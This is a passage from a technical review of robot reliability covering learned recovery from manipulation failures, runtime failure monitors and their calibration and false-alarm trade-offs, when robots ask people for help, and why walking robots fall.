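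The 2025 winners came ninth in 2026 with a larger team. On ten tasks that they reviewed in both years, their learned policy's rate of complete success rose from 20% to 36%, and the causes of failure changed. (If a run had several causes, they divided it equally among them, so the counts aren't whole numbers.)

| Cause of failure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy handling | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Wrong order or early stop | 13.0 | 6.7 |
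| Fall | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

Many of the early stops in 2025 happened because operators often kept recording after they had finished the task. The policy learned to copy this idle time and sometimes stopped before the job was done. For 2026, the team cut off the ends of the recordings. Clumsy handling became slightly more common, even though the team saw better recoveries from it. Larchenko and colleagues suggest this is because fewer runs now end early, so more reach the difficult handling steps.

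On one task, cooking bacon, the policy's q-score fell from 0.757 to zero. In seven of the ten runs, the tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in every demonstration. The lower position probably contributed, but the other three runs also scored zero.

### Going back before trying again

If demonstrations lack recoveries, people can record some. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. A person then watches the robot work and takes over when it is about to fail, for example when the tip of a hanger misses a shirt collar.

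In HG-DAgger, the person usually continues the task from the bad position. RaC has the person first move the arm back to a familiar position and then complete the step. A map on the person's screen shows where the grippers usually were in the original demonstrations. The run ends after that step, because later steps would start from a situation that the robot might never reach on its own. The team adds the intervention to the training data, retrains the policy and starts another round.

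The method relies on backing away being easier than completing the task. A hanger can be almost anywhere above the shirt before an attempt, but it has to go into the collar in one particular way. A policy therefore needs fewer examples to learn to back away than to learn the insertion.

Hu and colleagues tested this on three tasks with a pair of real arms, and on an assembly task in simulation. The first real task was to put a child's shirt on a hanger and hang it on a rack. The second was to snap an airtight lid onto a container, and the third was to pack a burger into a takeaway box with a spatula and close the box. These three tasks took 6, 10 and 9 rounds of interventions respectively.

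After training on five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a very similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu's team estimates at 89 hours of data. The two systems may be equally reliable, because a score of 78.3% in 60 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 66% to 87%. The newer system used far less data, but the robots and networks also differed. On the team's own robot, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as recording more full demonstrations, which is a fairer estimate of what the method contributes.

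RaC collects more recoveries relative to corrections than ordinary interventions do. In the simulated task, ordinary interventions produced 3 to 10 times as many images of corrections as of recoveries, compared with one to two times as many for RaC. In a small sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings, only 3.68% of recordings contained any recovery.

In the simulated task, successful runs were also generally longer under RaC than under other methods, because the robot backed up and tried again. Across training rounds, policies that made more recovery attempts in their successful runs also succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the later policies had also trained on more data, so the pattern doesn't show that giving one policy more retries would improve it at the same rate.

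The human work probably also took more than five hours, because someone has to watch the robot between interventions, and runs that succeed without help don't count towards the budget for human data.

### Learning from practice

Physical Intelligence combined interventions with practice in π*0.6, a VLA announced in November 2025. The robot first learns from demonstrations, then attempts the task many times while a person corrects some of its mistakes. A second network learns to predict from the camera images how close the robot is to finishing. Movements that turn out better than this network predicted are labeled good, and the rest are labeled bad. The policy learns from both kinds with the label as an extra input, and in use it always receives the "good" label. This lets it learn from failed attempts, which plain imitation would copy or throw away.

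The company says this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. It also says the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Successes per hour is a useful measure of recovery because a robot that needs five attempts at every cup will score poorly even if it eventually succeeds every time. If attempts took as long as before, halving the failure rate would double the average time between failures.

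A real robot also spends practice time returning to the start and checking the result. Both are much easier in simulation. For the 2026 competition, Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, practise some of the tasks that their learned policy did badly. The model saved the scene just before a hard part, tried it and checked which goal conditions were met. After several failures, it compared its movements with a person's, restored the scene and tried again. It kept its lessons in written notes and a saved conversation, without any change to its network.

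On 14 tasks, the agent averaged a q-score of 0.639 and the learned policy averaged 0.108. The gap would be smaller on a random selection, because the team chose tasks on which the agent had done better in trials or the policy had scored about zero. The agent succeeded in 8 of 17 first attempts at a new layout of a task it had practised.

These results would be hard to reproduce in a home. The simulation paused while the model computed its next move, but in a real kitchen the coffee keeps dripping while the robot waits, and nobody can restore the scene to how it was before the spill. A typical run took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and each run cost tens of dollars. He et al. cite another team that tried Astra once on each of the 100 tasks. Astra completed 37% of them, but preparing and running each task took more than 400 minutes on average.

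### Is recovery more important than precision?

Some evidence suggests that teaching robots to recover takes less training than teaching them to be precise. The gripper rule required no new training, and RaC needed only five hours of data.

Larchenko's team found that robots can sometimes learn to recover from mistakes even when their training recordings contain no examples of recovery. Policies trained on a single task made no attempt to recover, those trained on 50 tasks made hesitant attempts, and those trained on 100 made more frequent and confident ones. After dropping a beetroot, for instance, the robot picked it up and continued. Broad training probably helps because a situation that is strange in one task may be normal in another.

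Deliberate attempts to teach recovery had mixed results. The team wrote scripts that started from real failures and showed the robot how to get out of them. These raised success on the radio task from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. In the picture-hanging task, they fixed the targeted failure but not the task as a whole. For setting up a coffee station, people recorded 70 recoveries, totaling less than ten minutes. The average q-score was 0.367 with these recordings and 0.267 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As the main policy trained for longer, it closed most of the gap without the recordings.

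The team dropped the scripts because writing and checking them for 100 tasks would have taken too long. RaC would also take a long time at that scale. At five hours per task, 100 tasks would need 500 hours of data, plus the time people spend watching. That is a lot for a small team, but much less than the 1,950 hours of demonstrations that the 2026 competition supplied.

Recovery is of little use if the robot can't do the step itself. In another experiment by Larchenko's team, one AI model watched the learned policy and called in Astra when the robot stopped making progress. Astra got the robot unstuck and then handed control back to the policy. The team could not attribute any gain to these interventions. Two of the tasks, attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors, need very precise fitting. The policy scored zero on them with or without help, because after each rescue it faced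 the same step it couldn't do.

Time also limits how much recovery can make up for poor precision. In the 2026 competition, people took just under six minutes per task on average, so a robot working at human speed had about three minutes to spare. If backing up and trying again takes 30 seconds, it has time for five retries. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the robot notices every failure and can always try again. It will finish in time in only about 52% of runs if 10% of attempts fail, but in 99.9% of runs if 2% fail. Faster movement leaves more time for retries, and He's robot averaged 211 seconds in successful runs on 60 tasks, compared with 313 for people. But moving faster can make grasping harder. The 2025 winners sped up most movements by 30% and returned to normal speed when the gripper was opening or closing.

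Some retries make the situation worse. Each failed grasp can push an object further away or knock over the one beside it, until the robot can no longer reach what it needs. A robot can also use too much force when it retries. In RaC's simulated assembly task, a policy trained only on clean demonstrations once kept pressing too hard until the part went in. The run counted as a success, but pressing like that would break a wine glass. A robot that retries therefore needs limits on its force and number of attempts, and with fragile objects its first attempt needs to be precise.

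## Can a robot tell that it is failing?

A robot can retry a failed step only if something detects the failure. In the earlier 50-step example, nearly all the failures that remained after retries were undetected. If a robot stops when it fails, the task is delayed and its owner may have to go to it. If the failure goes undetected, the robot carries on, and its later steps build on the mistake. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, shows simulated robots that failed to grip an object but still made the movements for putting it down. In a kitchen, a robot that made this mistake while loading a dishwasher might go on to start it half empty.

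To catch such errors, engineers run a second program, called a runtime monitor, alongside the policy. It computes a score while the robot works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### What a monitor reads

Some monitors compare the policy's successive plans. If a robot carries out only part of each action chunk before predicting the next, the old and new predictions cover some of the same moments. These overlapping predictions mostly agree when the task is going well, but often differ widely when it is going badly.

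Other monitors detect unfamiliar observations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two small networks. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on images from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar images, so the size of the difference serves as a score. Since a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar image, the method also measures how scattered the policy's possible next movements are, and raises an alarm only when both measures are high.

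The policy's own network also contains signals of failure. *SAFE* trains a small network on the numbers in a VLA's final layer, using runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. Failing runs from different tasks tended to produce similar numbers, so the monitor may work on tasks it wasn't trained on. In simulation, it gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 82% of the time on tasks from its training and 77% to 78% of the time on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The check takes less than a millisecond, but training the monitor requires examples of failed runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids that requirement by measuring how far the numbers are from those produced on the policy's training data and combining the result with plan consistency. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tries to split the numbers into features that people can interpret and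 link to events in a run.

Finally, a vision-language model can use video to assess whether the robot is making progress. It takes the request into account, which most other monitors don't, but it is slow.

### One monitor from signal to threshold

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation that collects several earlier papers, describes a monitor called Sentinel. One half of Sentinel, STAC, checks whether the robot's successive plans agree.

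Suppose a policy predicts 16 movements and carries out eight before it looks again. The last eight movements of the old prediction and the first eight of the new one then cover the same moments. Comparing one old prediction with one new one would be misleading, because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may pick left once and right the next time by chance. STAC therefore draws a whole batch of predictions at each look and measures the statistical distance between the two batches. If both are half left and half right, the distance is small. If the first is all left and the second all right, it is large. The score is the sum of these distances since the start of the run:

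score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

where Dⱼ is the distance at the latest comparison. Adding them up catches a policy that jitters slightly all the time as well as one that makes a few wild jumps.

STAC's alarm threshold is set by conformal calibration. The team collects successful runs and ranks them by final score. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to land anywhere in that ranking. With 50 earlier runs, there are 51 possible places. If the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 scores, a new successful run can only exceed it by landing in one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or about 4%. The score never falls during a run, so a run that ends below the threshold cannot have triggered an alarm earlier.

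This method needs enough successful runs for calibration, but it needs no failed runs and no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution. With ten calibration runs, even setting the threshold at the highest score only limits false alarms to one run in 11, or about 9%. The limit does not cover missed failures, and Agia notes that guaranteeing a detection rate would also require data from failed runs.

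The other half of Sentinel is a vision-language model. It takes in the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing. The table shows results for a simulated task in which two mobile arms close a box. The altered boxes differed in size from those in the demonstrations, and the policy closed 41% of them.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms, familiar boxes | False alarms, altered boxes |
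|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images (policy's own image encoder) | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 7% |
| Vision-language model, single image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vision-language model, video | 77% | 11% | 5% |
| Sentinel (STAC or video) | 100% | 14% | 10% |

The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. The image monitor flagged every run with an altered box as a failure, including those in which the robot closed the box. STAC did much better because it measures how the policy reacts to the altered box.

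STAC is weak at detecting failures in which a policy steadily does the wrong thing, such as stalling or drifting. In tests where most failures were of this type, it caught 44% of all failures. Adding the vision-language model raised that to 93% but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. The model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit a glass.

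In tests on a real robot that pushed a chair into place, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. As with the success rates discussed earlier, the sample is small, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of about 72%.

Römer and colleagues retested STAC on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, using data from the Sentinel project. They measured a balanced accuracy of 71%, while Agia reports over 90%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures.) They averaged over ten threshold settings, which may account for some of the gap. They also found that adding up scores over a whole run, as STAC does, detects failures mainly because failed runs last longer.

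Drawing a batch of predictions also slows large policies down. In *SAFE*'s tests on one graphics card, drawing ten predictions instead of one made π0 take about one and a half times as long and π0-FAST more than twice as long.

### When the conditions no longer match

Conformal calibration assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Rearranging the furniture breaks this assumption. Scores may then rise even in successful runs, pushing the false alarm rate above the chosen limit, and the method does not detect that the limit no longer holds.

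Römer and colleagues set limits on false alarms between 1% and 10%, but their monitor exceeded them. With the two kinds of threshold that their guarantee covers, it flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs and caught 59% and 72% of failures. The excess false alarms could have come from the altered objects and positions in the test runs, or from training the monitor on its calibration runs, which the guarantee strictly rules out. A threshold without any guarantee scored best overall, catching 91% of failures and flagging 35% of successful runs.

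*RESCUE*, a simulation study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), tested several failure monitors and aimed to have each mistakenly flag only 5% of successful runs. A monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for a while flagged 7.25% of them, and one modelled on SAFE flagged 26.5% on held-out tasks.

The obvious remedy is to include likely changes in the calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions, both when training a SAFE-style monitor and when setting its threshold. It scored the monitors by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. On a real arm running π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81. With π0 it rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a rule that calls every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than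 half of the runs failed. Such a rule is useless, so F1 is a poor measure here, but the π0 result is also weak evidence for the monitors. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still miss changes that nobody included.

An owner could instead recalibrate with successful runs from the building itself, but fifty runs of every task after each rearrangement would be a lot of work.

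### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 steps a day and fails at 1% of them. Its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of the steps that go well. It therefore catches nine of the ten failures and flags about 20 of the 990 good steps. That makes about 29 alarms a day, of which only 31% are real.

In general, if p is the share of steps that fail, d the share of failures caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

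pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The share of alarms that are real falls as robots improve. If the same robot failed at only one step in 1,000, the monitor would catch about one failure a day and raise about 20 false alarms, so roughly 4% of alarms would be real. For half of all alarms to be real at the original failure rate, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%.

A false-alarm rate can apply to each step or to a whole run. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 2% per step would interrupt 64% of the 50-step runs in which nothing goes wrong, so it is much less strict than a rate of 5% per run. The conformal limit described above applies to a whole run, but readers need to check which rate a paper reports before comparing figures.

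Combining monitors doesn't remove the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its two monitors does, so it catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only when both of their scores are high. When they let either score trigger it, with the same kind of threshold, the monitor caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

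### After the alarm

A robot can respond to an alarm by pausing, trying again, retreating to a safe state or asking a person. The right response depends on the situation. Pausing does little harm when an empty hand is hovering over a table, but a robot pouring boiling water shouldn't stop halfway, and a robot in mid-stride may fall if it freezes, so a walking robot needs a separate fall predictor. Twenty false alarms a day are harmless if the robot only checks its grip again, but not if it abandons the task and starts over, because it then loses the work it has already done.

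An early alarm leaves more options. In examples from *ReAP* (2026) where a cloth slips out of a robot's right gripper or bunches up between its grippers, a program that predicts risk raises the alarm before one that recognises visible failures. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the warning comes in time.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how long a failing run can still be saved. They stored the state of the simulator and the policy at regular intervals, then returned to each stored state and tried two responses several times. The robot either carried on or followed a fixed routine of pausing, putting down anything it was holding, pulling its arm back and then continuing.

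A state counted as recoverable if a response gave at least an even chance of finishing the task in the time left. For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered LIBERO-Plus tasks, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state that was recoverable by carrying on, and 33 contained one that was recoverable with the routine. Counting either response, 34 runs contained a recoverable state, so nearly half of the failures had none.

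In one set of runs with a deliberately weakened policy, the same routine did harm, reducing the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. A team can't assume a standard retreat is safe and has to test it with its own policy.

Many alarms also came too late. In the failed runs that the routine could have saved, the last chance to do so typically came around time step 64 of 220. The monitor that waits for the hand to stop moving raised its alarm at time step 133 on average. Alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73% of these runs, because the chance to save a run often passes early.

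The study then calculated whether stopping a run on an alarm, resetting the scene and starting again saves time. It assumed that a reset takes ten times as long as a typical successful attempt. In 100 runs, about 14 fail. A perfect monitor that stops each of these immediately saves the time of about 0.23 resets per failure, or 3.1 resets in total. Each false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt, which together take as long as about 1.3 resets. The monitor therefore saves time overall only if it raises fewer than 2.4 false alarms in the 86 successful runs, a rate of 2.8%. Across two policies and different assumptions about timing, this limit ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%.

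None of the real monitors met this standard convincingly. With the two full-strength policies, no monitor was clearly better than never stopping a run, even though the monitors scored better in most comparisons on the usual measures of accuracy and timing. Using the recovery routine instead of a reset greatly reduced the penalty for an alarm, but the monitors still showed no clear benefit. On a weakened policy that failed 34% of the time, a SAFE-style monitor was slightly better than never stopping.

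These calculations leave out damage. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so stopping early saved only time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and an immediate stop prevented it, the acceptable rate of false alarms would rise to about 13% of successful runs by the same reasoning. For damage equivalent to five resets, it would be about 40%. A robot carrying wine glasses should therefore have a much more sensitive monitor than one sorting socks.

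Alarms can work well when engineers know the likely failures and have prepared a response. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a real robot packed reels in 40 trials and had 18 failures. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the prepared recovery worked in 13. The robot completed 35 trials, and no false alarm triggered a recovery. The system therefore detected and fixed 72% of failures, compared with the 89% assumed for d × r in the earlier retry example. This result comes from a single real task.

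### Asking a person for help

A robot should ask for help if the expected benefit is greater than the burden of interrupting someone. Suppose it has a 60% chance of finishing a task alone and a 95% chance with help. Asking is then worthwhile if the burden on the person is less than 35% of the value of the finished task. If help would only raise the chance from 60% to 65%, the robot should usually try by itself.

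*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) applies this idea to an exploring robot whose remote operator can show it where to go. The robot's network learns to predict how the mission will turn out with and without help. Training rewards progress and well-timed interventions, and penalises alerts that prove unnecessary or useless. The paper starts from the premise that constant or badly timed interventions add to the operator's work without improving the results.

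Whether asking for help works also depends on the person being asked. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes MICoBot, a robot that divides a task with a person by talking to them and estimates how likely they are to help. If the estimate is too high, the robot relies too heavily on the person, and if it is too low, the robot attempts steps it is bad at and the task fails more often. In one session, the estimate dropped to 5% after the person refused two requests in a row. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. The explanation may have changed the person's mind, but a single session can't establish that. The session does show that a few answers can change the estimate sharply, which could be a problem if someone refuses only because they are on the phone.

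If the robot with 29 alarms a day asked for help each time, people would probably start to ignore it. Suppose a slower second check, such as a vision-language model watching the video, confirms 80% of the real failures among these alarms and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. The person then gets about nine requests a day, of which seven are real. But nearly three of the ten daily failures go unreported, up from one. For a step that could start a fire, the robot should skip the second check and ask for help at every alarm.

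### What monitors miss

Some failures look normal in every signal a monitor reads. A robot that fetches the soup when someone asked for tomato sauce may have consistent plans, familiar images and internal features much like those of a successful run. A vision-language model given the request could detect the mistake if the camera shows the label. None of these monitors can detect a spill that is out of view and leaves no trace in the robot's other readings.

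Agia acknowledges that erratic behaviour and lack of progress may not cover every kind of failure, and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

Tests can also make monitors look better than they are. In *RESCUE*, every failed run lasted the full 220 time steps, so a plain timer separated failures from successes perfectly. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues scored only the early part of each run, the monitor that waits for the hand to stop moving gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one only 64% of the time, down from 98%. A detection rate therefore means little unless it is compared with a timer's.

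Kim and colleagues describe intervening when a robot is uncertain as an immature practice. Long tasks add a further difficulty because most of these studies label a run a success if one short task ended well. By that standard, the slanted plate from the earlier example is a success. If such runs go into the calibration set, the monitor's threshold will treat slanted plates as normal. To avoid this, a team would have to label each step by whether the rest of the job could still go ahead, which means watching much longer recordings.

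## Why do walking robots fall?

A walking robot has to keep working at its balance even when nothing has gone wrong.

A body stays up without effort if its centre of mass, the average position of its weight, is above its support area. The support area is the floor beneath and between the body's points of contact. A table stands because its legs enclose a large area. A humanoid carries its weight over two small feet, and whenever it lifts one, its support area shrinks to a single sole. Once the centre of mass has passed the edge of that sole, gravity tips the robot further and faster. Missura and Behnke (2020) call two-legged walking inherently unstable because the robot has to maintain its balance constantly. If a wheeled robot's computer crashes, the robot usually stops, but a biped in mid-stride falls over.

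### The capture point

A standing robot can slow a forward fall by pressing down with its toes. This moves its centre of pressure, the point where the floor's upward push effectively acts, ahead of its centre of mass. The centre of pressure can't go beyond the toes, so a robot moving too fast to stop this way has to take a step.

Pratt, Carff and colleagues, in *Capture Point*, worked out in 2006 when a robot must step and where its foot should land. They simplified the robot to a single mass that moves at a constant height h on a weightless leg. If x is the horizontal position of the mass and p that of the centre of pressure, the mass accelerates at

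a = (g/h) × (x − p)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A forward-moving mass therefore slows down while it is behind p and speeds up once it has passed it. For one position of the foot, the mass loses its speed exactly as it arrives above the foot, and the robot comes to rest. That position is the capture point. If v is the speed of the mass, it lies at

capture point = x + v / √(g/h)

 A review, *Dynamic Walking* (2020), credits Pratt and a researcher named Hof with introducing the capture point independently.

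Suppose the mass is 0.9 m high and moves forward at 0.5 m/s. The square root of 9.81/0.9 is about 3.3, so the capture point is 0.5/3.3, or about 0.15 m, ahead of the mass. If the toes reach only 0.12 m ahead, the robot must step. With those feet, it can recover without stepping only if a push leaves it moving at less than about 0.4 m/s. According to *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022), many push-recovery controllers compute the capture point and, if the feet don't cover it, make the robot step so that they do.

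The capture point keeps moving while the foot is in the air. Even if the robot presses its toes down as hard as it can, the distance from the toes to the capture point doubles about every 0.2 seconds. In the example, the foot would have to land 15 cm ahead of the starting point if it landed instantly, 24 cm ahead after 0.4 seconds and 56 cm ahead after 0.8 seconds. If the leg can't reach that far, the robot needs at least two steps to stop, if it can stop at all.

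The foot also has to grip the floor. In this model, it slides if its horizontal distance from the mass, divided by the height of the mass, is greater than the friction coefficient. One step can stop the example robot from a speed of up to about 1.5 m/s on a dry floor with a coefficient of 0.5, but only about 0.6 m/s on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2.

Real robots can do somewhat better than the model because they can also lunge or swing their arms. Pratt and colleagues represent this with a spinning wheel at the centre of mass, which expands the capture point into a region where the foot can land. *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments* (2026) still uses the simple version to plan steps for a biped called Digit in tight spaces, so that the robot can always stop within a set number of steps.

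### The 2015 DARPA finals

The best-documented falls happened in June 2015, at the finals of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Robots had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Operators helped remotely over a restricted data link. Many robots fell, and two video compilations of the falls drew about 1.5 million views in a month.

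In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong and reviewed the videos. The top six teams all reported major operator errors, each of which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Time pressure caused operators to make mistakes. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that any robot moved fast enough to lose control, although some people had blamed one robot's fall on rushing.

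Robots often pushed or pulled themselves over, for example by leaning on a tool or catching on a door frame. The researchers argue that their field had focused too much on recovering from outside pushes and too little on robots' own errors.

Small errors could cause a fall. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it came off the rough terrain. When the ground is lower than expected, a foot lands late, and by then the capture point has moved. A robot from the Florida institute IHMC fell twice on the first day. Its team told Ackerman and Guizzo, in *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, that a long step down on the rubble had bent the ankle to its limit, and that on the stairs a software bug had made the robot treat a foot that was only half on a step as fully supported.

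IHMC and two other leading teams had bugs they had missed despite extensive testing on replicas of the course. Several behaviours that had worked perfectly in the laboratory became erratic on a supposedly identical set-up. No robot used the stair rail or put a hand on a wall to steady itself, partly because every new contact changes the equations a controller has to solve. Programmers therefore tended to avoid contacts even where they would have made the task mechanically easier.

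The teams volunteered their reports, and Atkeson and colleagues had competed too. They don't count the falls by cause, so we don't know what percentage they mean by "often". Their evidence is useful for showing how falls happen, but not for ranking the causes. They report that no biped got up after falling. The only robot that did, CHIMP, had tracks as well as legs.

### Stopping in time

Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, entered an Atlas humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. By the team's own account, it was the only one that attempted every task without a fall or physical help from a person. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, explains that the robot avoided falling by taking four seconds over each 40 cm step, slowly enough to pause at any point, and by using software to check for signs that it was pushing itself over.

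The ordinary capture point is a poor warning of this, because it leaves out outside forces. A robot that leans on a stuck drill may be almost motionless, with its capture point safely between its feet, while the wall pushes it backwards. The team therefore estimated the horizontal force F on the robot from the difference between its expected and actual motion, and added a correction:

corrected capture point = capture point + Fh / (mg)

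where m is the robot's mass. (The team's correction also covers errors in the estimated centre of mass.) For a 60 kg robot with its mass 0.9 m high, a steady push of 60 newtons shifts the point by about 9 cm, which may take it past the heels.

If the corrected point left a safe region inside the support area, the controller cancelled all arm movements and froze the robot's pose, while the balance program kept running. This happened during the second run of the finals, when the robot's right forearm broke as it began to cut the wall. The loose arm wedged the drill in place and pushed the robot backwards. The freeze stopped the fall, and the operator then freed the robot.

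The recording of this incident also shows why other signals did worse. The position of the centre of mass usually gives a warning too late because it does not account for speed. The centre of pressure is noisy and causes too many false alarms. It moved away from the safe region while the robot was recovering, which looked like the start of another fall.

Freezing suits a slow robot with both feet on the ground, but not one in mid-stride. The corrected capture point also moves around a lot during normal walking, so a monitor has to compare the point's position with its expected path. Atkeson and colleagues suggest other warning signs, such as tiny foot slips, pressure at the edge of the sole, or a hand or foot that is far from its commanded position. More recent work, including *Standing Tall* (2025), also tries to predict the lead time, or how long the robot has before it falls.

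WPI-CMU's method also relied on people to respond after the alarm. On the first day, the robot put a foot down across two cinder blocks. The operators noticed, stopped it and worked out a way to step off. A robot working alone in a building would have to notice the problem, stop and find a way off by itself.

### Learning to walk in simulation

The robots of 2015 followed planned footsteps, and their controllers calculated the forces needed to keep them upright. Since then, researchers have increasingly trained walking policies by reinforcement learning in simulation, as *Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The policy in that paper receives depth images, the robot's joint positions and tilt, and a commanded speed, and outputs a target for every joint 50 times a second. In training, simulated robots cross stairs, ramps, gaps and platforms. They earn points for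 following the commanded speed and lose points for risky footholds, and a run ends if the torso touches something or tilts too far.

A policy trained this way gets a lot of practice at recovering because it has to keep acting after its own stumbles. It can learn where to put its foot after a trip without anyone calculating a capture point.

Developers also vary the conditions during training. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the company improved Spot, its four-legged robot, by running more than a million simulations with random stair sizes, ground roughness and friction.

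Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RPL*, trained a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, in two stages. They first trained a separate expert policy for each type of terrain, giving each policy an exact map of the ground and pulling on the robot's hands with varying forces to imitate loads. They then used DAgger, with the expert policies rather than people supplying the correct movements, to train a single policy that received only depth images with realistic noise and delays.

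The resulting robots are much harder to knock over than those of 2015. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers disturbed a real humanoid 20 times while it walked or ran. It stayed up 16 times, and after the four falls it got up and carried on. With only 20 trials, the true rate of staying up could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. When the robot was standing still, it stayed up in only 5 of 47 attempts. But the researchers also used those attempts to time how fast it got up, so they may have kicked it harder.

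### Where learned walking still fails

A walking robot can succeed on stairs in simulation and still fail on real ones. It saves effort by taking short steps and landing on the nearest edge, which works in simulation because simulated edges are more predictable than real ones. Zhu and colleagues compared their policy with a version that had no penalty for stepping on edges. Both succeeded more than 99.8% of the time going down simulated stairs. On real stairs, the policy with the penalty succeeded in 10 of 10 trials and the one without it in 6 of 10. Over three real obstacles, the totals were 28 of 30 and 17 of 30, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

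Robots also trip on the vertical face of a step, called the riser. *Mind Your Steps* (2026) tested a foothold-tracking policy 100 times on each of many staircases. With treads 30 cm deep, the results were:

| Step height | Success | Falls after hitting the riser | Falls from lost balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 cm | 95% | 3 | 2 |
| 10 cm | 76% | 19 | 5 |
| 12 cm | 56% | 39 | 5 |
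| 13 cm | 12% | 70 | 18 |

Most stairs in buildings have steps higher than 13 cm. The table shows how quickly a policy can go from reliable to useless as conditions change, so a robot's success on shallow steps is little evidence that it can climb higher ones. The table doesn't show a limit for humanoids in general, because other policies do manage steps above 13 cm, and the one in *RPL* climbed steps of 20 cm.

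The width of a staircase can affect whether a walking robot gets through it. In simulation, the full *RPL* policy completed a course with unfamiliar, narrow stairs in all 20 runs. A version trained without randomly hiding the sides of the depth images completed only 2 of 20. Both versions had copied the experts about equally well in training, so the training error did not reveal the difference.

A step is even harder to handle if the robot can't see it. When Zhu and colleagues removed the depth images in simulation, the robot still got down stairs 99% of the time, but it crossed only 68% of gaps and never got onto a high platform. Their real robot has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the ground behind it when it steps backwards. Zhang and colleagues add a rear camera and warn that a robot's own arms can block its view of the ground. Carrying a large object, such as a laundry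 basket, would probably block the view too.

Loads affect a robot's balance as well as its view. When trained without forces applied to its hands, the *RPL* policy completed the simulated course in only 6 of 20 runs with hands weighing 2.5 kg. In one run on the real robot, a 2 kg load swung on its hook and pulled the robot off balance, even though the robot had been trained with such forces.

Slippery and soft ground cause different problems. On a wet floor, the robot has to detect the first small slip and shorten its steps. On gravel, sand or snow, the ground gives way under the foot, and Atkeson and colleagues note that a robot has to press out a firm foothold before shifting its weight onto it. *ReLoco* includes examples of recoveries on grass, but no measured success rate for them.

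Most walking tests also leave out the work a robot would be doing. A door that springs back or a drawer that sticks can pull a robot over, as the 2015 finals showed, and a policy trained only on open ground may respond badly. Walking slowly through a crowded room may also be hard. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) measured a G1 at 28 speeds and found that its gait was least even and least human-like at low speed. The study didn't count falls, but it suggests that slow walking gives the robot less momentum and requires finer control of balance.

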